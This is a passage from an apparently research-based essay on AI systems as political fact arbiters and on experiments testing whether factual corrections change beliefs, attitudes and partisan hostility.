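So Grok is now about as close to any one fact-checker as another fact-checker would be. This is a good result for the AI, but it also means that professionals disagree on four in ten of the posts that people ask about. Some of that disagreement is probably over shades of truth, because clear verdicts are confirmed more often. When Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model recheck a sample of Grok's answers, it agreed with 84 percent of the "true" verdicts and 80 percent of the "false" ones that it could resolve. Still, someone who dislikes a verdict on a contested post can often find a qualified person who would have ruled differently.

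Renault and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

Naming the model adds no evidence about the claim, so it can matter only by changing how much people trust the verdict. Democrats and Republicans see Grok's owner very differently, and he has publicly promised to change its politics, while Perplexity has no comparable public figure behind it. Moon and Kahlor's finding that an AI label softens partisan bias may therefore apply only to AI systems that people don't yet associate with a political side.

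### Bots that lean left or right

A politically slanted arbiter might still work if people listened to it. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking bots from GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other did the same for the right. Participants weren't told about the slant, but they saw examples of each bot's sources, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for the left-leaning bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. Most participants recognised the slant.

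In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines from 1 to 5. They then questioned one bot about four of the headlines and the other bot about the remaining four, and rated each headline again. Trust rose by 0.93 points on average when a bot correctly confirmed a true headline, and fell by 0.78 points when it correctly rejected a false one. For false headlines, the distance between the participant's politics and the bot's made no detectable difference. For true headlines, it mattered only when the news was politically unwelcome. People then gained less trust in the headline if a bot on the other side confirmed it.

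These results suggest that people give a slanted arbiter's verdicts only slightly less weight. But the bots differed less than their sources suggest. Each had to cite one or two fact-checking sources such as Snopes where it could, and each gave the correct verdict on 80 to 91 percent of headlines, depending on the experiment and the kind of headline. Participants therefore mostly received accurate verdicts with a partisan slant. The researchers had no comparison group that rated the headlines twice without a bot, so some of the change may reflect participants giving the answer they thought was expected.

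People also believed the bots when the bots were wrong. When a bot labelled a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it would have risen if the bot had correctly confirmed it. False headlines that a bot labelled true gained 0.45 points.

In the second experiment, 293 people chose their own bot. Most liberals (88.8 percent) and moderates (75.4 percent) picked the left-leaning one, while most conservatives (64.2 percent) picked the right-leaning one. Trust in the headlines again moved in the direction of the bot's verdicts. Liberals and conservatives had started out trusting true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press about equally. After they consulted their chosen bot, conservatives trusted the true headlines it had labelled correctly slightly less than liberals did. The right-leaning bot was also somewhat worse at recognising true headlines, getting 80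 to 86 percent of them right, compared with 88 to 91 percent for the left-leaning one.

Hanania argues that few people would want an AI marketed as telling them what they want to hear, because propaganda only works on people who think they are being told the truth. The choices in this experiment do not contradict him, since a liberal who picks the bot that reads The Guardian may sincerely think it is the accurate one. So even if nobody wants to be flattered, people can choose different arbiters along party lines simply because they disagree about which sources are reliable, as they do in Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's model.

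### AI-written notes that both sides rate

X has another fact-checking system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, but human raters still decide which ones it shows.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to write the notes, and they instructed it to look for sources from across the political spectrum. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers. Each AI note was labeled as written by AI, so the ratings also reflect what people think of AI.

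Raters found the AI notes more helpful and less slanted than the human ones. On posts that had both kinds of note, raters who gave a note less than full marks called 15.4 percent of the AI notes argumentative or biased, compared with 22.3 percent of the human ones. They were also more likely to say the AI notes had good sources. But they called more of the AI notes unnecessary (36.6 percent, compared with 25.7 percent), often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion.

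The paper's main result is that AI notes got better ratings from people across the political spectrum, but nearly all the gain came from the centre and left. On a scale where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the researchers' model gives these average scores:

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
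| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

No group of raters liked the AI notes less than the human ones, and on average all groups rated them fairly highly. But the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning raters was about 0.11 for AI notes, up from about 0.03 for human notes. One likely reason is the choice of sources. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes and Snopes in 3.9 percent, compared with 1.6 and 0.7 percent for people, whose most common source was X itself, in 18.7 percent of their notes. Earlier research found that conservatives tend to distrust sites like Snopes. Although the AI searched for sources on both sides and wrote in more neutral language, right-leaning raters found its notes hardly more convincing than those by amateurs.

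The study was not a randomized experiment. X lets AI writers see a post only after enough users have flagged it, so their notes usually arrive later and collect fewer ratings. The raters were volunteers, and they rated how helpful a note was, not whether it had changed their beliefs. Even so, the study is the best evidence on how people from both sides judge AI verdicts on live disputes, and it suggests that a more careful arbiter gains trust unevenly.

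### Whether neutrality can last

Grok and Perplexity rate Republicans' posts "inaccurate" more often than Democrats' posts, as professional fact-checkers do. Community Notes also flags Republicans more often, according to Indicator's *Effects of fact-checking interventions*, even though volunteers from both sides decide which notes appear. The simplest explanation for this agreement among such different systems is that false claims are more common in Republicans' posts on X. But a Republican who sees only the verdicts would see the same pattern if all the systems were biased.

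Bayes' rule shows how quickly this could destroy trust, even in an arbiter that is always right. Suppose Anna and Ben each start out thinking it equally likely that the arbiter is good, meaning right 90 percent of the time, and that it only guesses. It then rules against ten unrelated claims that Anna thought 70 percent likely to be true and Ben thought 30 percent likely. Anna would expect a good arbiter to rule against 34 percent of such claims and a guessing one to rule against 50 percent, so each verdict lowers her trust a little. After all ten, she thinks there is only a 2 percent chance that the arbiter is good, while Ben thinks there is a 94 percent chance. If five of the ten verdicts had instead gone against claims that Anna thought 30 percent likely to be true, her estimate would have fallen only to 37 percent.

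An arbiter could try to avoid this by ruling against both parties equally often, but unless the parties were equally truthful, it would have to make mistakes on purpose. If 400 of every thousand claims from one party were false and 200 of every thousand from the other, the arbiter would have to overlook 200 false claims from the first party or reject 200 true ones from the second.

Community Notes avoids this problem by showing no note when the two sides disagree. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and political data on 13 countries, and concluded that requiring agreement leaves too much polarizing content without a note. An arbiter that rules only where both parties already accept the answer would keep their trust, but would rule on few of the disputes that divide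 them.

One advantage of an AI arbiter is that it often confirms claims. Professional fact-checkers choose what to check and mostly choose falsehoods, so only 8 percent of their verdicts are "true", by Wack and Warren's count across 39 organisations. Grok answers whatever people ask. It rated as true 51.4 percent of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict, and 52 percent of those about politics and government. A Republican who consults it regularly will therefore see it confirm many of their beliefs, which should slow the loss of trust in the example above. Americans seem to expect this balance. In a survey of 1,000 adults, the median guess was that Grok rates between 45 and 54 percent of the claims it checks as true.

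An AI can also show its evidence, which would let people judge a verdict without relying on the arbiter's reputation. So far, Grok usually hasn't done this. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4 percent of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8 percent gave no support. People who already trust Grok may not mind, but everyone else has little evidence for judging its verdicts.

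Critics have begun to accuse AI of bias, as conservatives accused fact-checkers. An opinion piece in Issues & Insights (2026) cites academic studies, some from 2023, as proof that the leading models lean left. Much of that research tested models that companies have since replaced, but the accusation can persist. A single error can also do harm. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft Community Note that wrongly dated MSNBC's footage of a large protest in Boston to 2017. X never published the note, but screenshots of it spread, Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim, and people accused the network of manipulation.

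Pressure can also come from an arbiter's owner. In 2025 Musk cited a killing as proof that "the far left is murderously violent", and Grok told users that the evidence did not support him. According to Fast Company (2025), he replied that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and added, "Working on it." Republicans think Grok is on their side, so if a source is more persuasive when it contradicts its own side, these are the verdicts most likely to persuade them. Musk also has the most reason to remove these verdicts.

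A subtler change would be for an AI to describe each side in that side's own terms. Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written online encyclopedia, may already do this to some extent. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The same was true for only about half of Democrats. On both sites, the more conservative a politician's voting record, the more conservative the author seemed, but the effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia. Grokipedia did not favour Republicans more in races where Musk's political committee had spent money, so a direct order from the owner is not the obvious explanation. Politicians' supporters might well find such biographies fair, since each reads somewhat as they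 would have written it. But a reference work that wins trust this way gives up some of the common ground that an arbiter is supposed to provide.

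## From factual beliefs to political attitudes

An AI fact arbiter that both sides trusted could bring their factual beliefs closer together without changing how they vote. To test whether attitudes follow beliefs, researchers correct a claim, then ask people whether they believe it and what they think of the politician or policy it concerns. Corrections usually change beliefs noticeably but attitudes very little.

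### Two corrections of Donald Trump

Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, ran two experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, when loyalty to a candidate should make people hardest to persuade. The first tested a fact-check of Trump's July speech to the Republican convention, which described a country overrun by violent crime. At the end of September, 4,186 people each read one of five texts. A control group read about birdwatching, a second group read a news article about the speech, and a third read the same article with a fact-check citing official figures, which put the 2015 homicide rate at half that of 1991. The last two groups also read a reply from Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort. He rejected the figures in both versions, and in one he added that the FBI could not be trusted because it had not recommended prosecuting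 Hillary Clinton over her emails.

Participants then rated on a five-point scale whether crime had fallen or risen over the previous ten years, with higher numbers meaning more crime. Among Trump supporters in the sample from the polling firm Morning Consult, the average was 4.17 without the fact-check, 3.31 with it, and about 3.6 when Manafort's objections followed it. His objections seem to have weakened the correction without cancelling it. Any politician contradicted by an AI arbiter could respond the same way. In the larger sample, from Mechanical Turk, the fact-check moved Trump supporters by 0.97 points and Clinton supporters by 0.92, another case of parallel updating.

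Trump's supporters learned from the correction, but they rated the article as less accurate and less fair when it included the fact-check. In the Morning Consult sample, they also rated federal crime statistics as less accurate, even though their own answers about crime moved towards those statistics. The fact-check did not detectably change opinions of Trump among his supporters or Clinton's.

The second experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate. Trump had said that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. As soon as the debate ended, participants read this statement, and a random half also read a fact-check saying that unemployment had fallen in both states and that each had gained 70,000 jobs in a year. Participants then rated on a five-point scale whether unemployment there had gone up or down. The fact-check lowered the average answer by 0.54 points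 among Trump supporters and 0.34 points among Clinton supporters. Five days later, Trump supporters who had read the fact-check were less inclined to say that he had won the debate, but they liked him about as much as those who hadn't read it and were just as likely to vote for him.

These experiments were too small to detect a slight change in attitudes. In the Mechanical Turk sample of the first experiment, Trump supporters who read the fact-check rated him 0.21 points lower on a five-point scale than those who read the uncorrected article, with an uncertainty range from a fall of almost half a point to a tiny rise. Even if the true effect were 0.21 points, it would hardly reduce polarization. The gap between the two camps' ratings of Trump was 2.54 points among people who read the uncorrected article and 2.39 among those who read the fact-check, which is 6 percent smaller.

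The researchers also corrected only one claim at a time, by a politician so well known for exaggeration that his supporters had probably learned to overlook it. Voters may respond more to fact-checks of candidates they know less about. Nyhan and Porter's team mention a 2017 study by Amanda Wintersieck in which students watched a debate from a statewide race and thought better of a candidate's performance when a fact-check confirmed that the candidate had been honest. An AI arbiter that often confirms claims, as Grok does, could have a similar effect in lesser-known races.

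### Campaign claims, climate, vaccines and immigration

The 2020 experiments by Coppock and colleagues measured attitudes far more precisely, because they covered many more claims and people. Participants used a feeling thermometer to rate the person or group each claim was about, such as Amy Coney Barrett after the false claim that she had made homophobic remarks. The fact-checks lowered belief by 10.5 points but raised these ratings by less than half a point out of 100, and the paper's introduction gives the figure as less than a quarter of a point. The false claims had also lowered the ratings by less than half a point, so the fact-checks had little effect to reverse.

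Barrett was the target of a false claim, whereas Trump in 2016 had made the false claims himself. An arbiter's verdict could in principle hurt a liar or help a victim, but on these results it does very little of either.

Corrections have had similarly small effects on attitudes to policies. In *Can presidential misinformation on climate change be corrected?* (Porter, Wood and Bahador, 2019), participants read or heard Trump's misstatements about the climate. Corrections made participants more accurate on average, with smaller gains among Republicans than Democrats, but did not increase support for climate policies. Even the gains in accuracy may not last long on this subject. Porter and two other researchers later tested news articles about climate science, which produced gains that Porter called "fleeting" (Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics, *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change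 Drops Amid Skeptical Content*). Opinion articles that cast doubt on the science nearly eliminated them.

*Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* found that corrections made the beliefs of 10,600 people more accurate by 0.16 on a four-point scale, but found no effect on their attitudes to vaccines or their intentions to get one. A person who refuses a vaccine because of a false rumour has an obvious reason to reconsider once it is corrected, but the change in belief was so small that any change in intention was likely to be smaller still.

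The longest series of experiments concerns the number of immigrants. The political scientist John Sides writes on the website Good Authority that Americans in one of his studies estimated that 28 percent of the population was foreign-born, when the true figure was 12 percent. According to a common theory, people who think a minority is large feel more threatened by it, so the true figure should reassure them. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) tested this in seven survey experiments over 11 years, reported in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*. In each experiment, they gave the correct figure to a random part of a nationally representative sample. Across the seven experiments, this did not consistently change attitudes to immigration.

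One reason may be that people's attitudes to immigration are only weakly related to their estimates of the number of immigrants, as Rekker and Harteveld found among Dutch voters. Correcting those estimates may therefore give people little reason to change their attitudes.

Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, gave Americans correct information about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare. The effect on attitudes was again muted, even though welfare use bears more directly on whether immigration costs taxpayers money. Motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts", both mentioned in the paper's subtitle, are possible explanations.

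### Why the step is small

Simple arithmetic explains much of this pattern. Suppose that a voter's rating of a politician is the average of twenty equally important considerations, each scored from 0 to 100, such as the economy, abortion, crime, and the politician's party and manner. A correction that moves one score by 10 points moves the rating by half a point, because the change is multiplied by the score's weight, which is one twentieth. To move the rating by 5 points, corrections would have to move ten of the scores by 10 points each.

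The number twenty is an invented illustration, and real considerations are not equally important. Party probably matters far more than any single fact. Still, the example shows that people can accept a correction, apply it fairly and end up with almost the same opinion. A voter who supports Trump because of abortion has no reason to abandon him on learning that the homicide rate has halved since 1991.

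Most surveys are too small to detect a tiny effect on political attitudes, so they would usually find no effect even if a tiny one existed. If thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 56,000 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point difference. Asking people for their ratings both before and after the experiment would reduce that number, but most surveys would still have too few people.

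People may also change how much weight they give a consideration. Suppose someone's attitude is the average of twenty reasons for opposing immigration, each scored at 80 out of 100. If a correction about welfare lowers one score to 70, the average falls to 79.5. If the person instead decides that welfare was never the point and stops counting it, the average of the other nineteen is still 80. Changing the weights in this way could protect an attitude from a fact the person sincerely accepts.

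People can also accept a fact but argue about who caused it. Bisgaard (2019), in *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning*, ran four experiments in the United States and Denmark in which people read either good or bad news about economic growth. Supporters of different parties updated their view of the economy in the same way, but they gave their own party credit for good news and blamed others for bad news. Showing participants credible arguments for and against holding the government responsible did little to reduce this bias, because people found the same argument more or less convincing depending on whether the news was good or bad. When asked open questions that did not mention the government's responsibility, people came up with convenient explanations themselves.

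If this pattern is common, a successful AI arbiter could change what people argue about without ending the argument. Two people who had disagreed about whether the economy grew would now agree that it did but disagree about whether the president deserved the credit. The arbiter could help less with that question because it is harder to check. The pattern is not universal, however. Nyhan and colleagues asked their participants to explain the trend in crime. They expected Trump supporters who accepted that crime had fallen to credit tougher policing and longer prison sentences, but found no evidence of this.

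### What remains after a correction

A correction may fail to undo the impression left by a false claim, even when people fully believe the correction. In three experiments reported in *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) found that negative political information continued to shape attitudes after it had been discredited, even when the correction came immediately. She calls these effects belief echoes.

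Thorson's earlier dissertation (2013) describes two ways in which an echo can arise. In the first, which is largely unconscious, the accusation affects people's feelings more strongly than its correction does. This happened to supporters of both parties. In the second, people accept that a candidate did not take a particular bribe, for example, but reason that a candidate who attracts such stories has probably done something else wrong. People did this more when the false claim fitted what they already thought of the candidate, so this kind of echo could widen a partisan divide that the correction was supposed to narrow.

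Praise seems to work differently. In three experiments, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler discredited positive claims about a politician and found what they call a "punishment effect", in which people thought worse of the politician afterwards. So a refuted false claim can hurt a politician whether it was an accusation or a compliment.

This may not matter much in real campaigns. In experiments by Coppock and colleagues, false claims about well-known people and groups barely changed ratings, so any echo would be small. The effects are probably larger for politicians whom voters have only just heard of, because one story then makes up a larger share of what voters know about them. More encouragingly, Thorson's dissertation also found that politicians suffered when people learned that the politicians had made false claims. Trump's supporters in 2016 may have been unusually forgiving.

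### Confidence in elections

The main evidence that corrections can change attitudes comes from experiments on Americans' trust in their elections. In a September 2024 Gallup poll, 84 percent of Democrats but only 28 percent of Republicans were confident that the votes for president would be cast and counted accurately.

Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in October 2020 for *Fact-checking Trump's election lies can improve confidence in U.S. elections*. Half were in a control group that read no fact-checks. The others saw six PolitiFact articles about Trump's false claims that the coming election was unsafe, and had to stay on each article for at least 30 seconds. Everyone then answered questions such as whether all votes would be counted fairly and whether election officials would treat people equally. The fact-checks raised confidence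 in the election by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale.

Confidence rose by about 6 points among strong Democrats, who needed the increase least, and by 2 points among independents. Among strong Republicans, the estimate was a fall of 1 point, which is indistinguishable from no change. Later researchers therefore cite the study as a failure to persuade Republicans. Corrections that worked like this would widen the partisan gap wherever Republicans are the less confident party. The fact-checks had no detectable effect on whether people voted.

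A correction about one election may not change views of others. In the 2022 race for governor of Arizona, ballot printers failed at some polling places in Maricopa County, and supporters of the Republican candidate, Kari Lake, said this was a plot against conservative areas. Lake lost narrowly to the Democrat, Katie Hobbs. Carey, Chun and colleagues, in *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, gave about half of 2,896 Americans an edited Associated Press fact-check of the claim and the rest an article on birdwatching. The fact-check lowered belief that only conservative areas had problems by 0.27 on a four-point scale, but it lowered belief that Hobbs won through fraud by only 0.06. It had no measurable effect on confidence in the national vote of 2022 or 2020, or on beliefs about how common fraud was.

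The effect therefore shrank with each step away from the corrected claim. About a month later, the first effect had fallen to 0.11 and the researchers could no longer detect the second.

People can reasonably accept a correction about one Arizona election without trusting elections more in general. Someone who learns that printers also broke down in liberal parts of one county learns little about ballots in Georgia two years before. Carey and colleagues also suggest that people answer broad questions with whatever comes to mind, without checking whether the answer fits what they have just learned about Arizona. Participants came from across the country and may not have cared much about an Arizona election. More than half had already given the most trusting answer to several of the general questions, which limited how far the average could rise, although the researchers found no sign that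 the effect depended on people's initial answers.

The most successful experiment was much more demanding. In the four days before the 2024 presidential election, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026) recruited 871 conservative Republicans online for *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*. Half, chosen at random, worked through about 24 short modules on election security, on topics such as how officials keep track of ballots and whether non-citizens had voted in 2020. They could highlight text, take notes and question an AI tutor, and they had to answer a quiz correctly after each module before going on. The modules also refuted false claims made by Democrats, such as that the Trump campaign had worked with Russian officials to alter vote counts in 2016. The control group used the same format to learn about the three branches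 of government.

After treatment, belief in the integrity of American elections in general was 9.6 points higher in the treated group than in the control group on a 100-point scale (a standardized effect of 0.64). Belief in the integrity of the 2020 election was 10.9 points higher (0.71). Among people who began below the midpoint of the scale, both differences were about 15 points. Two weeks later, after Trump had won, the differences in the whole sample had shrunk to 3.6 and 3.4 points.

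That is about a third of the original effect, but it may understate how much people retained. The researchers assumed that anyone who skipped the second survey had returned to their starting view, and Trump's victory may have raised confidence in the control group too. Stagnaro and colleagues cite polling suggesting that Republicans became more trusting of elections after 2024 and Democrats less so. Winning and losing seem to affect confidence in elections at least as much as information does.

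### Dose, payment and the choice of outcome

The election experiments differed in how much information participants received, what reasons they had to read it, and what questions they answered afterwards. The figures below give the results on a common 100-point scale.

| Correction | Outcome | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| One fact-check on Arizona | Belief in the claim about ballot printers | −9 |
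| One fact-check on Arizona | Belief that Hobbs won through fraud | −2 |
| One fact-check on Arizona | Confidence in the national vote | None detected |
| Six fact-checks of Trump's claims | Confidence in the 2020 election | +2.6 overall, none detected among strong Republicans |
| About 24 modules, Republicans only | Belief in the integrity of elections in general | +9.6 |
| About 24 modules, Republicans only | Belief in the integrity of the 2020 election | +10.9 |

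The most obvious explanation is the number of corrections people saw. Bailard and colleagues showed people six corrections rather than one, and suspected that this was why they found an effect on attitudes where others had not. In the example of the twenty considerations, six corrections would add up if each affected a different consideration, but would add up much less if they all affected the same one, because they could move only one score.

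But more evidence alone is not enough to change attitudes. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War* tested whether several fact-checks of pro-Kremlin claims would change people's attitudes to the war, in experiments that included Russians in wartime. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs but did not change views of the war. Six fact-checks also failed to change the attitudes of strong Republicans in 2020. The 2024 modules contained more information than those six fact-checks, but they also criticised false claims from both parties, whereas the fact-checks all contradicted Trump. Republicans may have trusted the modules more because of this balance. The 2024 experiment cannot separate the effect of balance from the effect of quantity, because every treated participant received both.

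Payment is a second possible explanation. Participants earned $8.85 on average, and much of that depended on their quiz and final test answers. The control group could earn the same bonuses for learning about the branches of government, so money alone did not raise confidence in elections. The researchers also told participants that they would earn nothing for changing their beliefs.

Payment may still have made the information more effective by getting people to read it carefully. In the treated group, those who scored higher on the final test gained more confidence in elections, while the control group showed no such link. This is consistent with learning the facts having caused the change, but how much people learned was not randomly assigned, and those who learned more may have been more open to begin with. Before the experiment, the researchers also turned away people who did not want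 to take part in a long study. That does not bias the comparison between the two groups, but participants were probably more patient than the average Republican. Few people who consult a chatbot will work through two dozen topics and pass a test on each.

The third explanation, and probably the most important for polarization, is that the outcome was itself close to a factual belief. Stagnaro and colleagues asked how often non-citizens vote and how likely it was that fraud had changed the 2020 result. The modules dealt with these questions directly, so the corrected facts made up most of the considerations behind the answer, rather than one in twenty, as in the example. The effect, about 10 points, is also close to the 10.5 points by which an ordinary fact-check lowered belief in a false claim in 2020.

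The result is therefore best read as a large change in a broad and politically important belief. That is still notable, because Republicans had held this belief for years and it had become part of the party's identity. Unlike the Arizona fact-check, the modules also affected views of an election they did not discuss, raising expectations of a fair 2024 vote by 8.5 points. But the paper's outcomes all concern elections, so they do not show whether participants thought better of Democrats or worse of Trump, who had told them that the 2020 election was stolen.

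The same reasoning may explain an exception in the research on immigration. In a 2023 study that Carey and colleagues describe, Emily Thorson and Lamis Abdelaaty corrected mistaken beliefs about the contents of American refugee policy, and support for refugees rose. Correcting beliefs about the policy's results had no such effect. People who object to a policy because they misunderstand its rules may have few objections left once they understand them. An arbiter is likely to change the most minds when opinions depend mainly on one mistaken belief, but few disputes between the parties are like that.

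### A month of CNN

Sustained exposure to different information can also move opinions on policy. In a September 2020 field experiment, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid some regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative cable channel, to watch its rival CNN. Columbia Journalism Review (2022) reports that the viewers said they watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week and that 92 percent called themselves Republicans. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the 304 people in the treated group received $15 an hour and watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week, while the other 459 kept their usual habits. The researchers regularly quizzed the treated group to check that they were watching.

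By the end of the month, the people who had switched were 6 percentage points more likely to believe that other countries had handled COVID-19 better than the United States, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail, according to the Washington Examiner's *All the news that partisans want to watch*. Some other attitudes shifted slightly. Support for voting by mail is an opinion on policy, but it moved about as much as the factual judgement about COVID-19. The study was published as *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025).

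At 5.8 hours a week, the viewers saw more than 20 hours of CNN in a month, compared with a minute or two for a typical fact-check. CNN also chose which stories to cover, so it could tell these viewers about subjects that Fox rarely mentioned, beyond correcting what they already believed. An AI arbiter usually answers only the questions people ask it, and a viewer who has never heard that other countries had fewer deaths is unlikely to ask about it.

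The experiment also depended on paying participants. PolitiFact quotes Broockman as saying that partisan media have real power partly because "its consumers don't want to watch alternatives". Using a chatbot takes less effort than watching a disliked television channel for a month, which may be its main advantage here. But people would still have to use it often, and on subjects that their usual sources cover misleadingly or not at all.

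### AI that argues for a candidate

People who believe AI can influence politics draw the most encouragement from experiments in which a chatbot changed how people felt about candidates. In research published in *Nature* in December 2025, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues had voters in three countries talk briefly to AI. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations moved people towards the candidate they liked less. Even in the run-up to the 2024 American election, bots arguing for Trump moved Harris voters towards him, and bots arguing for Harris had the same effect on Trump voters. The Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that such dialogues "can meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions".

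These results show that information can change political preferences when there is enough of it. In a companion paper in *Science*, the bots that supplied the most information were more persuasive than those that told the best stories or tailored their message to the listener. The same bots produced the most false statements. According to Scientific American, attitudes shifted even when the bots' claims were wrong, so a change of attitude after a conversation is no evidence that the person has learned anything true.

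However, the researchers had instructed these systems to persuade, and a fact arbiter has a different task. An advocate picks facts that favour one candidate, so the considerations it changes all move in the same direction. In the twenty-consideration example, an advocate that raised eight considerations by 10 points would raise the candidate's rating by 4 points. An arbiter that gave equally strong facts on both sides might raise four and lower four by the same amount, leaving the rating unchanged.

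A balanced answer could still reduce attitude polarization if people already knew the facts that favoured their own side. The four familiar facts would then change nothing, and the four unfamiliar ones would lower each voter's rating of their own candidate by 2 points, narrowing the gap between the two candidates' supporters. The dialogues did not test this, because each bot argued for one candidate. The effect also depends on people asking for the case against their own side, or on the arbiter offering it unprompted.

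## From factual beliefs to hostility between parties

A person can accept every disputed fact, and even think a little less of their own candidate, and still despise people who vote for the other party. Whether an AI fact arbiter would reduce partisan animosity depends a lot on what it corrects.

Some corrections are about the world, such as the crime rate, the safety of a vaccine or the number of votes cast in Georgia. Others are about what the other party's supporters are like, believe and want. An arbiter could rule on both kinds, since police statistics can show whether crime rose and a survey can show whether most Republicans think their party should ignore an election it loses. But only the second kind gives partisans direct information about the people they dislike.

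### Corrections about the world

Researchers have hardly tested whether correcting a claim about the world makes people less hostile to the other party. Most experiments on corrections measured attitudes toward politicians and policies, which barely changed. *Factual belief polarization between Democrats and Republicans* (2024) reviews the earlier work, finds no experiment that tested this link, and reports a new one that does.

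In January 2022 the researchers recruited 2,253 Americans, of whom 2,054 passed a short maths test and went on to the experiment. A randomly chosen third read four facts: the richest tenth of households have 18 times the after-tax income of the poorest tenth, immigrants and their children make up 26 percent of the population, climate scientists are more than 99 percent sure that humans are the main cause of climate change, and defence takes 11 percent of the federal budget. Participants used feeling thermometers to rate Democrats and Republicans, and the people on each side of each issue. The researchers measured hostility as the gap between the two ratings in each pair.

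Learning the four facts did not narrow the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, or between their ratings of the two sides on income, immigration or climate. On defence spending, the gap grew. This was unexpected because Democrats had overestimated defence spending much more than Republicans had, so learning the lower figure should have given Democrats less to resent.

The increase may have little to do with the fact itself. People who read the facts rated the two sides after saying how much the country should spend, while the comparison group rated them before that question. A third group also rated the sides after that question, but gave their own estimate of spending instead of reading the true figure, and they too became more hostile over defence. Perhaps thinking longer about an issue is enough to strengthen people's feelings about it.

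The experiment could also have missed a small improvement. If the measure of hostility has a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment with about 685 people per group can reliably detect only differences of at least four or five points. That is about the average effect of treatments designed to reduce partisan animosity.

An Indian experiment also suggests that correcting a false claim may not remove the hostility it caused. After the 2021 elections in West Bengal, researchers showed people a false message that played on divisions between social groups. *Misinformation, Narratives, and Intergroup Attitudes* (2025) reports that people questioned after reading the message expressed more hostility to the other group than people questioned beforehand, and that corrective information did not undo the harm. The researchers suggest that the message may have affected feelings directly rather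 than by changing factual beliefs, which resembles Thorson's belief echoes.

Alam and Gill (2026) argue in *Partisan Animosity as Blame* that partisan animosity is a form of blame, directed mostly at what people suppose their opponents believe and intend. People rarely see their opponents' actions, but they do see their opponents' opinions online. This theory may explain why facts about the world do so little to reduce animosity. On this account, a Democrat who learns that defence takes 11 percent of the budget has learned nothing about why Republicans want to spend more, and can still think the motive is cruelty.

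The theory also suggests that corrections about the world might reduce hostility when the false claim is an accusation against the other party, such as the claim that Democrats stole the 2020 election. Someone who stops believing this loses a reason to blame Democrats. Stagnaro and colleagues weakened this belief among Republicans, but did not report whether those Republicans also felt warmer towards Democrats.

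### What people get wrong about the other party

Many people are badly wrong about who makes up the other party. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* cites a survey in which people guessed that 38 percent of Republicans earn more than $250,000 a year (the true figure was 2.2 percent) and that 32 percent of Democrats are gay, lesbian or bisexual (the true figure was 6 percent). The political scientists Ahler and Sood found that correcting such errors reduced hostility.

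Mistakes about the other side's values may do more damage than mistakes about its income. Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy*, surveyed 2,200 Americans in two studies. Members of both parties valued democratic principles such as free and fair elections. But Democrats thought the average Democrat valued them 56 percent more than the average Republican did in the first study, and 77 percent more in the second. Republicans thought the average Republican valued them more, by 82 and 88 percent.

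The largest test of corrections about the other party comes from a competition. For *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) asked academics and activists for short online treatments that would make Americans less hostile to the other party or less willing to break democratic rules. They received 252 proposals and chose 25 with the help of an expert panel. They tested all 25 in one experiment with 32,059 Democrats and Republicans, who answered the same questions so that the results could be compared.

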